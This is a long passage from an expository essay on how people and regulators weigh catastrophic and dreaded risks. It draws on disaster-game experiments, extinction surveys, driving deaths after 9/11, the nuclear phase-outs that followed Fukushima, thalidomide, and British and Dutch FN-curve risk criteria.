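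Both experiments were about choices made in advance, whereas *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) looked at what people do once a disaster has happened. It analysed a computer game in which 841 students in Australia and Britain chose a house to live in for each of 400 rounds, earning points and losing many if a disaster struck. In one village, a disaster came in 1 round out of 100 and hit 90 per cent of the houses. In another, it came in 1 round out of 10 and hit 9 per cent. Each house therefore had a 0.9 per cent chance of damage per round in both villages, and the game displayed these odds throughout.

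Over the whole game, students chose the two villages about equally often. But after their first disaster, 52 per cent of those hit by a large one left the village, compared with 28 per cent of those hit by a small one. The disaster did not change the risk in either village, so the large one provoked a stronger reaction without giving students any more information. This may be why people rate large disasters as dreadful yet show no aversion to them in surveys, where no disaster has just happened. In the game, however, students could lose only their own points.

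### Why someone might prefer to risk the disaster

A possible disaster usually comes with a better chance that nobody dies. In Sunstein's example, one option is certain to kill 200 people, while the other is a gamble with an even chance that nobody dies. People dislike condemning a few to certain death, which they can avoid by choosing the gamble.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave another reason in 1968. He imagined a family of four who must fly when one of the four available aircraft is defective and nobody knows which. If they split up, exactly one of them will die and three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a three in four chance that all survive and a one in four chance that all die. Each person's chance of survival is the same either way, so Schelling thought the family should fly together and that society should help them do so. The argument works well for families, because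 much of the harm of a death falls on the survivors. It works poorly for the largest disasters, because it implies that killing everyone would be better in one respect, since nobody would be left to grieve.

Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that fairness can also favour the more catastrophic risk. Suppose a planner can either give two people independent 10 per cent risks of death, or give one of them a 20 per cent risk and the other none. The expected number of deaths is the same, but only the first option, which is fairer, could kill both people.

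| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% each | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 20% and 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Expected deaths are 0.2 in both rows, but sharing the risk equally moves 2 percentage points of probability from one death to the extremes, 1 point to no deaths and 1 point to two. Anyone who prefers equal shares must therefore prefer a 1 per cent chance of no deaths plus a 1 per cent chance of two deaths to a 2 per cent chance of one death, which is called catastrophe acceptance. Keeney showed that any way of valuing death tolls that favours fair shares also implies catastrophe acceptance.

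Fairness probably explains some of the results that look like catastrophe acceptance. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10 per cent risk of dying, while giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5 per cent risk and the southerners with 15 per cent. Ten people would be expected to die either way, and all but one participant chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance, but the death toll would be only slightly more variable with equal doses (a variance of 9, against 8.75). Participants' views on which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly.

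Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that Keeney's proof assumes independent risks, which limits its relevance to real catastrophes. If a coin toss decides which of two people dies, the risk is shared fairly and the death toll is always one. In a reactor accident or a pandemic, people's risks are usually linked the opposite way, so that they survive or die together. Everyone can then face the same risk while the possible death toll is enormous.

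### Why the disaster might be worse

The President and Vice President fly separately because the country needs one of them alive to govern. Disasters can also destroy things that survivors depend on. Courts and insurers can deal with thousands of separate accidents, but Rheinberger and Treich doubt that courts would still be working after a large asteroid strike. A planner can count this harm in addition to the deaths, without giving each death more weight. It is a good reason to spend more on preventing a disaster that could break a society, but little reason to treat a plane crash differently from the same number of road deaths. Some European regulators nevertheless limit how often accidents of a given size may happen.

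Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, argue that a disaster also reduces a population more over time than the same number of deaths spread out. In their simplest example, a population of 40 consists of ten children, ten young adults, ten older adults and ten elderly people. In each generation, everyone moves up one group, the elderly die and every young adult has one child. A disaster that kills five young adults in the first generation cuts the population to 35 and then permanently to 30, because the dead have no children. A disease that kills one young adult in each of five generations also cuts the population to 30, but more slowly. If the number of people alive in each generation is added up, the total is 20 lower with the disaster than with the disease.

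In larger simulations, including one based on the US population in 2010, Bodemer and colleagues compared a disaster with the same number of deaths spread over ten years. The disaster again caused a larger population loss over time, especially when it killed children or young adults. They conclude that it is reasonable to fear such disasters more than hazards that kill steadily.

But timing explains the whole difference in the simplest example. The disaster strikes at the start, while the disease victims die later on average and have more time to live and have children. If the disaster happens in the third generation instead, halfway through the disease, both populations total 205 over the six generations. The example therefore shows that early deaths reduce a population more than late ones, which is true of deaths from any cause. Bodemer and colleagues have a stronger argument about age.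 Pandemics, earthquakes and terrorist attacks often kill children and young adults, while heart disease and most cancers kill mainly the old, so the same number of deaths can mean many more years of life lost. A planner could account for this by counting those years, whether the deaths happen together or separately.

People may also not feel the size of very large disasters. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero found that fear of a hazard stops growing once it kills about 100 people. If so, some survey respondents may accept catastrophic risks because they cannot imagine large numbers of deaths, and their answers would be a weak guide to policy on hazards that could kill millions.

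### Extinction

Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit separated these two losses by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills 100 per cent. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only extinction ends humanity's future.

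Catastrophe aversion based on the number of deaths produces Parfit's answer only if it is implausibly strong. If a disaster's badness is proportional to the number of deaths raised to the power 1.2, killing 99 per cent of people is 98.8 per cent as bad as killing everyone. The power would have to be about 69 before the last 1 per cent of deaths mattered more than the first 99 per cent. Parfit's view depends on counting people who do not exist yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that humanity could have 10^16 or more future lives, about a million times the number of people now alive. On a person-affecting view, we count only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, so the loss of those future lives does not make extinction worse.

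Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what other people think. They replaced the wars with an unspecified catastrophe, and changed 99 per cent to 80 per cent to make recovery more believable. Participants first ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference between the first and second outcomes was greater than the difference between the second and third. People who thought the second difference was greater considered extinction uniquely bad.

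The researchers also varied the question for some participants. One version replaced humans with zebras, and another made people infertile instead of killing them. A third asked participants to remember the long-term consequences, and a "utopia" version said that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows what percentage of those who gave the expected ranking considered extinction uniquely bad.

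| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Infertility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Parfit's guess was right, and the other versions of the question suggest why. More people considered extinction uniquely bad when nobody they cared about died violently, although the increase among Americans in the infertility version could be due to chance. Reminding people of the future roughly doubled the share who held this view in both countries. Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what follows. Participants who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning were also somewhat more likely to consider extinction uniquely bad.

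The reminder may also have suggested which answer the researchers wanted, since it asked people to consider the long term and then told them that extinction would leave no future. Even then, half of the British participants and most of the Americans disagreed with Parfit. Some may hold something like a person-affecting view. A separate survey asked 183 Americans whether an extra happy person makes the world better, and their average answer was close to the middle of the scale. The last column of the table shows that people who already regard existential risk as the most important cause agree with Parfit, but it doesn't show whether agreeing with him led them to that cause.

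Newer surveys suggest that people worry about extinction but treat it as one problem among many. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 66 to 70 per cent of people in the United States and China thought extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, while 7 to 9 per cent thought it would be good. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Americans ranked extinction sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes.

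Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before it became society's top priority. The median answer was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. Spread over a century, a 30 per cent chance is about 360 deaths per 100,000 people a year, slightly below the current American death rate from heart disease and cancer combined. The 5 per cent estimate is equivalent to about 50, close to the American rate for all accidents. Someone who counted only deaths among people alive now, and gave priority to the biggest killers, might therefore choose a threshold of roughly 30 per cent. Participants probably did not do this calculation, but their answer suggests they gave little extra weight to the loss of humanity's future.

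The answers varied a lot with the question. When asked about extinction on its own, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants about a threat to a city of one million people, the median threshold for extinction fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but they gave extinction no higher priority against other issues than other participants did. A short course on multiplying probabilities by consequences did not raise its priority either, though it lowered the median estimate of the risk from 12 to 5 per cent. Participants may have had reasons the surveys did not measure. For example, 92 per cent of one American group thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but nobody asked them how much a given amount of money would achieve.

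## What happens when people avoid a dreaded hazard?

In the game that Liang and colleagues analysed, students who fled a disaster gave up a few points to move house, and one of the villages open to them was completely safe. Real choices seldom include a completely safe option, because people who give up one hazard still have to travel, heat their homes and treat their illnesses, and whatever they use instead carries its own risks. Avoidance saves lives only if the replacement kills fewer people than the original would have. Researchers have tried to make this comparison for terrorism and nuclear power, where both the dreaded hazard and its ordinary replacement had long records.

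### Driving instead of flying

After hijackers crashed four airliners in the United States on 11 September 2001, Americans flew less. Passenger miles were 20 per cent lower in October than a year earlier, 17 per cent lower in November and 12 per cent lower in December. A nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles carried about the same chance of death as driving 12 miles. A traveller who drove 600 miles to avoid a nonstop flight therefore faced about 50 times the risk of dying (600 ÷ 12).

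In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many people who gave up flying after the attacks drove instead, and that some died as a result. In the last three months of 2001, 353 more people died on American roads than the average for the same months of 1996 to 2000. That was more than the 256 passengers he counted on the four hijacked planes.

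*Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) extended the count to a full year. Gigerenzer started with the average number of fatal crashes in each calendar month from 1996 to 2000, which ranged from about 2,500 in February to 3,500 in August. Crashes in the first eight months of 2001 had run nine a month above these averages, so he added nine to each. Crashes exceeded the resulting expected numbers by 317 in the last three months of 2001 and by 1,188 in the first nine months of 2002, a total of 1,505. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, so he estimated 1,595 extra deaths.

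The surplus averaged about 125 crashes a month. In the five earlier years, the largest departure from a month's average was typically about 115, so a single month with that surplus would mean little. But all twelve months were above the expected number, which is hard to attribute to chance. It is harder to show that people who avoided flying caused the surplus.

### Rival counts and rival causes

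Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan projected road deaths from the trend between early 2000 and early 2001 instead of using a five-year average. They estimated 1,018 extra deaths in three months, 9 per cent more than expected, according to the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004). Both calculations use the same number of actual deaths, so the whole difference from the estimate of 353 comes from the choice of baseline.

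Three economists at Cornell University, Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon, used deaths in commercial-vehicle crashes as a comparison group for deaths in non-commercial ones, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Fear of Flying Leads to More Driving Deaths* (2005). Lorry drivers face the same weather and road conditions as everyone else, but they are not choosing between driving and flying. The economists found that only the non-commercial deaths rose.

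| Researchers | Period | Basis for the expected number | Extra road deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer, 2004 | October–December 2001 | Average of the same months, 1996–2000 | 353 |
| Sivak and Flannagan, 2004 | October–December 2001 | Trend from January–August 2000 to January–August 2001 | 1,018 |
| Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009 | Late 2001 | Time trends, weather and road conditions | 327 a month |
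| Gigerenzer, 2006 | October 2001–September 2002 | 1996–2000 average, plus nine crashes a month | 1,595 |

Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon thought the total might be as high as 2,300, because the effect weakened only gradually.

In 2009 Jenny Su and four colleagues challenged Gigerenzer's claim that Americans drove more after the 2001 attacks and that more died on the roads as a result. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) summarises the dispute. Gigerenzer had pointed out that Americans drove 2.9 per cent more miles in late 2001 than a year earlier, compared with growth of only 0.9 per cent before the attacks. But mileage grew by an average of 2.91 per cent a year from 1970 to 2004, so late 2001 looks normal. Su and her colleagues found no significant national increase in driving or road deaths. Road deaths did rise significantly in the Northeast, where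 the attacks took place, and so did citations for alcohol or drugs. They concluded that stress had made people drive worse.

Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 that the national test of mileage had used only nine data points, three months in each of three years. By their calculation, it had less than a one in four chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the data. Using state figures, they found that monthly mileage per person rose by 27.2 miles in late 2001, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the previous five years. Mileage rose most in states with many miles of highway per person, and less clearly in states near New York, and traffic deaths rose in the states where driving rose.

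Given the reply, people probably did drive more, but the extra miles explain only some of the deaths. An extra 17.3 miles a month for each of 285 million Americans comes to about 15 billion miles over three months. At the usual rate of about 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, that would cause roughly 220 deaths. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon made a similar calculation with a larger increase in mileage and attributed about 185 of their 327 monthly deaths to it. Stress is a reasonable candidate for the cause of the remaining deaths. In Israel, Guy Stecklov and Joshua Goldstein found that fatal road accidents rose by 35 per cent three days after terrorist attacks.

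Some of the extra driving did not replace flights. Local roads accounted for 45 per cent of the increase in road deaths that Sivak and Flannagan found, and pedestrians and cyclists suffered more than their share of it. On rural interstates, the obvious alternative to flying, mileage was 4 per cent higher than expected but deaths were only 1 per cent higher. A comment on *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* warned of an ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring what individuals did from totals for a whole population. Only records of individual crashes could show whether the drivers had given up a flight. The closest evidence is that fatal accidents rose more among drivers from out of state, who were more likely to be on long trips.

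Mileage also stayed high when fatal crashes returned to their old level, so the two did not move together as closely as Gigerenzer's argument requires. He argued that the extra driving ended after a year, because growth in mileage fell to 0.5 per cent in the winter of 2002–03. But that growth was measured from the previous winter, when mileage was already high, so mileage should have fallen if people had gone back to their old habits.

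It therefore seems very likely that some people died because they drove instead of flying, and they may have outnumbered the passengers who died on the planes. The popular figure of six times as many is probably too high, because it includes every extra road death, whether or not the person who died was avoiding a plane.

Fear may not have been the only reason people switched from flying to driving. Simon told The Cornell Daily Sun that the team "cannot distinguish at all" between fear and the hassle of airport security. Rossiter and Dresner (2004), in *The impact of the September 11th security fee and passenger wait time*, found that a new ticket fee and longer waits both moved travellers onto the roads, and that the waits probably mattered more. Deaths caused this way would result from the government's response to terrorism, and better public understanding of the odds would not have prevented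 them.

Ayton and colleagues object that calling the switch a mistake relies on hindsight. The attacks might have been the first of many, and 14 weeks later a man tried to blow up another American airliner. But driving 600 miles would have been safer than flying only if flying had become about 50 times as dangerous. A traveller in October 2001 could not rule out such an increase, though it would have taken a long and successful campaign of attacks.

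### Trains in Madrid and London

On 11 March 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. López-Rousseau (2005), in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, looked for the American pattern in Spain. Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months, as Americans had taken fewer flights after 9/11, but road traffic and fatal accidents also fell.

Spain had fewer cars (586 registered per 1,000 people in 2004, compared with 808 in the United States in 2001) and better public transport. Spaniards had also lived through decades of bombings, which may have made one more attack less alarming. This is hard to test because nobody measured dread in Spain. A study of Israel between 2000 and 2003 offers some indirect support. During a long wave of attacks, hotel visits by foreign tourists dropped sharply while visits by Israelis hardly changed. But foreigners can easily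 holiday somewhere else, so the difference may reflect how hard it was for people to avoid Israel rather than how much they feared the attacks.

London had also experienced decades of bombings, yet people there did switch. On 7 July 2005, bombs on three underground trains and a bus killed 52 people. Ayton and colleagues predicted the year's travel and casualties by extending earlier trends for each month or four-week period. Over the next nine months, underground journeys were 7.1 per cent below the prediction and cycling was 10.6 per cent above it. Cycling in London killed about 16 times as many people per trip as the underground. In the second half of 2005, London had 1,604 cyclist casualties, 214 more than predicted. Car casualties were slightly below the prediction.

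Most of those 214 people were injured rather than killed, and we cannot tell from the figures whether any particular cyclist had switched from the underground. There is also at least one rival explanation, although Ayton and colleagues find it hard to think of any. London's charge for driving into the centre rose from £5 to £8 three days before the bombings, which may have led some people to cycle instead. The higher charge would not explain why fewer people took the underground, so fear probably played some part.

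### Nuclear power after Fukushima

Governments can also make the switch for everyone. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. Japan then stopped all its reactors and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) studied how the higher prices affected health. Because the accident had caused the increase, they could treat it almost as an experiment. They found that people used less energy and that more of them died during very cold weather.

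A study of Japan's reactor shutdown after the Fukushima accident estimated that higher electricity prices led to about 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, home to 28 per cent of the population. It compared this with about 1,230 deaths from the evacuation around the plant, and concluded that stopping the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The two figures are almost equal, so the conclusion depends on people in the rest of Japan having reacted to prices in much the same way. A revised abstract keeps the finding about cold weather but drops the comparison. Radiation killed very few people, and the evacuation deaths also resulted from avoiding it, since many of the dead were old or ill people who did not survive the move.

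Germany's response to the Fukushima accident has received more study. Before 2011, its 17 reactors supplied roughly a quarter of its electricity. It closed eight of them within months of the accident and two more by 2017. To estimate the effect of the closures, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and the output of individual power plants. They used it to predict each plant's output with and without the closures. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

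The next step was to estimate how much extra pollution each plant emitted and how many people it would kill. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reports about 12 per cent more local air pollution, 1,100 more deaths a year, and a total cost of 12.2 billion dollars a year, including 8.7 billion for the deaths. Dividing 8.7 billion by 1,100 gives a value of a statistical life of about 7.9 million dollars. For each of some 82 million Germans, the added risk is about 13 micromorts a year, roughly what an average American faces from all causes in half a day. A risk that small is easy to overlook, and nobody can tell which deaths it caused.

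In the journal version, Jarvis and colleagues lowered the total cost to between 3 and 8 billion euros a year, still mostly from deaths. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) estimates that the extra coal caused 24,000 premature deaths over 15 years. WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power, so its figure deserves more caution, but it works out at 1,600 deaths a year, the same order of magnitude as the academic estimate.

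These totals depend on an estimate of what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors. This is uncertain because output data for individual plants were available only for 2015 to 2017, and the country was changing its whole energy system, more than doubling its renewable capacity between 2010 and 2017. The plan to close the reactors also predated the accident. Around 2000 the government negotiated the closure of every reactor by 2022, and shortly before the accident a later government extended the newest ones into the 2030s. Part of the cost therefore comes from the older plan rather than the reaction to Fukushima.

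### What the German count leaves out

Closing the reactors also reduced the risk of an accident and the amount of nuclear waste. In their working paper, Jarvis and colleagues report that even the largest estimates of these benefits are far below the closures' estimated cost of 12 billion dollars a year. In the journal version, which estimates a lower cost, they conclude that policymakers would still have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to consider the closures worthwhile.

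A rough calculation supports them on deaths. Suppose each of the ten closed reactors had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per year, the figure from the American study of 1975. There would then be an average of one melt among them every 2,000 years. To match 1,100 pollution deaths a year, the average melt would have to kill 2.2 million people. Even if melts were ten times as likely and pollution killed only a third as many people, the average melt would have to kill more than 70,000. United Nations agencies have projected several thousand deaths from the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, the worst so far.

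Nuclear accidents also cause harms other than death. Fukushima forced more than 100,000 people from their homes and made land unusable for years, and someone might reasonably give up a good deal to avoid that. The argument about nuclear waste is weaker, because Germany must store the waste from decades of operation whatever it does, and closing plants early only limits how much more it produces. Opponents of nuclear power can also reply that a government worried about both hazards could have closed coal plants first. This is a fair criticism of German policy, but the coal smoke still harmed the people who breathed it.

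More than 81 per cent of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out in a 2015 survey. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that people overestimate the danger of accidents and notice air pollution less. Some supporters may instead have given great weight to evacuation, contaminated land or their distrust of the operators, none of which a count of deaths includes.

### When early caution was right

Airliners had been flying for decades by 2001, and Germany's reactors had been running for decades by 2011. Travellers and ministers could have estimated the harm from switching to alternatives before they switched. With a new technology, that estimate may be impossible, or it may be wrong because the worst harm has not yet happened.

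This happened with thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957. The usual sleeping pills, barbiturates, killed people who took too many, while an overdose of thalidomide seemed harmless. A comparison of known deaths would have favoured the new drug. In 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, thought the evidence of safety was thin and kept asking for more. Early in 1961 she read a British doctor's report of nerve damage in patients taking the drug, and then asked whether it was safe in pregnancy.

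Late that year, doctors in West Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. There were 17 known cases in the United States, where the company had given doctors samples for trials.

Kelsey had not foreseen the malformations. She was right to wait because the evidence that thalidomide was safe was poor, and she would have been right even if the drug had turned out to be safe. Waiting also did little harm because Americans already had other sedatives, though barbiturates continued to kill some of their users. Her decision is famous partly because the danger proved real, just as the switch from flying to driving in 2001 looks foolish partly because the hijackings did not recur. German ministers knew far more about the hazard of nuclear power when they gave it up, and the coal that replaced it was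 already known to kill people every year.

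## Are governments stricter with new hazards, and should they be?

Frances Kelsey could hold back thalidomide because a 1938 law made manufacturers show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The law exempted drugs already on the market, so phenobarbital, a barbiturate sold since 1912, stayed in use without that proof. Many later laws make the same distinction between existing and new hazards.

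### Prove it safe, or prove it harmful

The lawyer Peter Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, described an old-new division in how American agencies regulate hazards. They mostly control new hazards by screening, which means nobody may sell the product or run the plant until the agency approves it. They mostly control old hazards by setting standards, so people carry on as before until the agency orders a change. Huber's examples of screening were aircraft, new pesticides and nuclear power stations, while cars, older chemicals and coal smoke only had to meet standards.

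| | Screening | Standard setting |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove the case | The applicant must show that the product is safe | The agency must show that the hazard is serious |
| Who pays for the evidence | The applicant | The agency |
| What delay does | Keeps the product off the market | Lets the hazard continue |
| Whether the cost to industry counts | Rarely | Almost always |

Whether a product reaches the market can depend on who pays for the safety evidence. If a company must pay 20 million dollars to test a harmless pesticide and expects to earn 19 million from it, the company will not apply for approval.

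Two Supreme Court cases show that US law treats old hazards more leniently than new ones. In 1980 the Court threw out a limit on benzene in workplaces because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had not shown that existing levels posed a "significant risk". By contrast, the Food and Drug Administration can refuse a new food additive simply because the maker has not proved it safe. In 1981 the Court upheld OSHA's limit on cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis. The law required a limit that the textile industry could afford, and OSHA expected 15 per cent of textile workers to have the disease even under the new limit. An agency would be very unlikely to approve a new food additive expected to cause disease at that rate.

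Huber attributed the stricter treatment of new hazards less to fear than to legislators' belief that excluding a new hazard costs less than removing an old one. They believe this because firms and customers complain loudly when they lose something they already have, while people who would have benefited from a product that never reached the market don't know what they missed. Huber also doubted that familiarity explained why the law treats old and new hazards differently, since officials knew little about the dangers of asbestos or wood fires either. So the pattern in the law may be due as much to ordinary politics as to the dread that rating studies measure.

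Parts of this account are out of date. Huber complained that American patients waited years for drugs already on sale elsewhere, but by 2012 the FDA was reviewing new drugs faster than the European and Canadian regulators. The European Union's chemicals law, in force since 2007, requires safety data on old and new chemicals alike. American law treated the two differently for longer. The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later because the agency had not shown that its rule was the least burdensome option. Congress changed the law in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned the last kind of asbestos still in use.

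### Synthetic chemicals and natural ones

The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether regulators respond to the size of a cancer risk or to its source. He used a database of cancer tests on laboratory animals and a regression, which estimates how each feature of a chemical affects its chance of being regulated when the other features are held constant. *Carcinogen Regulation* (Viscusi, 1995) concluded that severity played a very small role and that the main influence was whether the chemical was synthetic or natural. *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* (Viscusi, 2006) gives the simple comparison of synthetic and natural chemicals for the FDA.

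| | Synthetic chemicals | Natural chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 267 | 98 |
| Not carcinogenic in tests | 50% | 52% |
| Regulated by the FDA | 47% | 34% |

Synthetic chemicals were about 1.4 times as likely as natural ones to be regulated, although Viscusi found the synthetic group less carcinogenic overall. If the FDA had treated both groups alike, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

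Viscusi's explanation, ambiguity aversion, is weak because laboratories had tested all of these chemicals, and experiments have found little dislike of unknown odds when the chance of loss is small. The old-new division explains the result better. Food law requires approval for additives and mostly leaves natural foods alone, and in 1958 Congress barred any amount of an additive that causes cancer in people or animals. An official with no fear of synthetic chemicals would have produced much the same figures by applying these rules. Treating natural chemicals as strictly would also be impractical. Coffee contains more than 1,000 of them, and 21 of the 30 that scientists had tested caused cancer in rodents, but no agency is going to ban coffee.

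The database also measures how potent a chemical is, not how much of it people consume, and risk depends on both. In the 132 federal decisions about carcinogens that Travis et al. (1987) reviewed, agencies regulated every chemical with an estimated risk above 4 in 1,000 for the most exposed people. A chemical's origin could therefore affect the decision only when the risk was smaller.

Agencies' methods of estimating risk can also overstate the danger of hazards that scientists know little about. Nichols and Zeckhauser's *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) describes how the EPA chose a cautious assumption at each step of a calculation, from how much of a chemical a factory emits to how rat tumours translate into human ones. If a risk is the product of five factors and each estimate is double its expected value, the result is 32 times too high (2^5). For the dry-cleaning fluid perchloroethylene,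 using two possible values for each of three factors produced estimates that differed by up to a factor of 35,000.

Suppose two hazards each have a best estimate of 1 death per 100,000 people, but the highest plausible figure is 2 for the well-studied one and 50 for the new one. An agency that regulates based on the highest plausible figure will treat the new hazard as 25 times worse. Nichols and Zeckhauser warn that this can lead to more deaths, because it diverts money and attention from larger, well-measured risks.

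The costs of safety rules show how large such distortions might be. Viscusi (1996), in *Economic Foundations of the Current Regulatory Reform Efforts*, lists the cost per life saved of American safety rules. He took 5 million dollars per life saved as the most a worthwhile rule should cost.

| Rule | Lives saved a year | Cost per life saved (millions of 1984 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic restraints in cars, 1984 | 1,850 | 0.3 |
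| Fire-resistant aircraft seats, 1984 | 37 | 0.6 |
| Benzene at work, 1987 | 3.8 | 17.1 |
| Asbestos ban, 1989 | 10 | 104.2 |
| Formaldehyde at work, 1987 | 0.01 | 72,000 |

On these figures, the formaldehyde rule cost 720 million dollars a year to save one life a century, while the restraints cost 555 million a year to save 1,850 lives every year. But the most extreme numbers are unreliable. The government had rejected 8 of the 20 rules that Viscusi lists as failing the test, and the lawyer Lisa Heinzerling showed in 1998 that many of the high figures came from heavily discounting future lives and replacing the agencies' risk estimates with much lower ones. The pattern also has little to do with novelty, since industry had used benzene, asbestos and formaldehyde for decades. The table is better evidence that governments spend more to prevent cancer than accidents. This is partly because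 the Department of Transportation applied a cost-benefit test to its rules, while the EPA and OSHA read their laws as excluding one.

### Writing down an acceptable risk

Agencies could avoid some of this unevenness by setting one acceptable level of risk for everything. The EPA looked for such a level in the 1980s and could not find one. According to Fischhoff's *Acceptable Risk* (1994), the agency concluded that acceptability depends on several things, including whether people choose the risk, whether anyone compensates them, and what the alternatives are. Fischhoff agrees, arguing that people accept activities rather than risks, and will take a larger risk for a larger benefit.

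Britain has nevertheless written down numbers. HSE, the workplace safety regulator, developed them for reactors in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) and extended them to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). They divide a person's yearly chance of death from an activity into three regions:

- Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, the risk is unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances.
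- Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable.
- Between these levels, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than its benefit justifies.

A "tolerable" risk is one that people put up with for now in return for the benefits, while expecting the operator to keep reducing it. A neighbour at the public limit would face 100 micromorts a year, about six times the risk of dying on Britain's roads given in the Newcastle survey. The limit for workers is ten times looser, which makes sense if workers choose the job and are paid for it. Chauncey Starr had claimed that the public accepts 1,000 times more risk when it is voluntary, so HSE gives consent much less weight than he did. HSE was stricter with a new and dreaded hazard when it set the public benchmark for new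 nuclear stations at 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the general limit.

Limits of this kind do not restrict how many people may die together. A plant could keep every neighbour's risk below 1 in 10,000 and still be able to kill thousands in one explosion. Some regulators therefore use an FN curve, where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The general form is

F = C ÷ N^a

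where C sets how strict the limit is overall and a sets how much rarer larger accidents must be. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the limit is a straight line with a slope of −a.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats a risk of 50 or more deaths in a single accident as intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. A line through that single point with a slope of −1 has C = 50 ÷ 5,000 = 0.01. The Dutch criterion for industrial sites uses a slope of −2 with C = 0.001.

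| Accidents that kill at least | British line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 people | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

An accident ten times larger must be ten times rarer under the British line and a hundred times rarer under the Dutch one. On the British line, 100 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year and 1,000 deaths at 1 in 100,000 a year both multiply out to 0.01 expected deaths a year, so each death counts about the same however many happen together. On the Dutch line, expected deaths fall from 0.00001 a year for the smaller accident to 0.000001 for the larger. The Dutch line therefore builds in catastrophe aversion, which most surveys have failed to find in the public.

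The Dutch treat their line as a guide, and local authorities can approve a site above it if they give reasons. HSE estimates that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites are over the 50-death limit. Both lines apply to one site at a time, so ten plants just below the line together create almost ten times the frequency of disaster allowed for one.

### Should policy follow dread?

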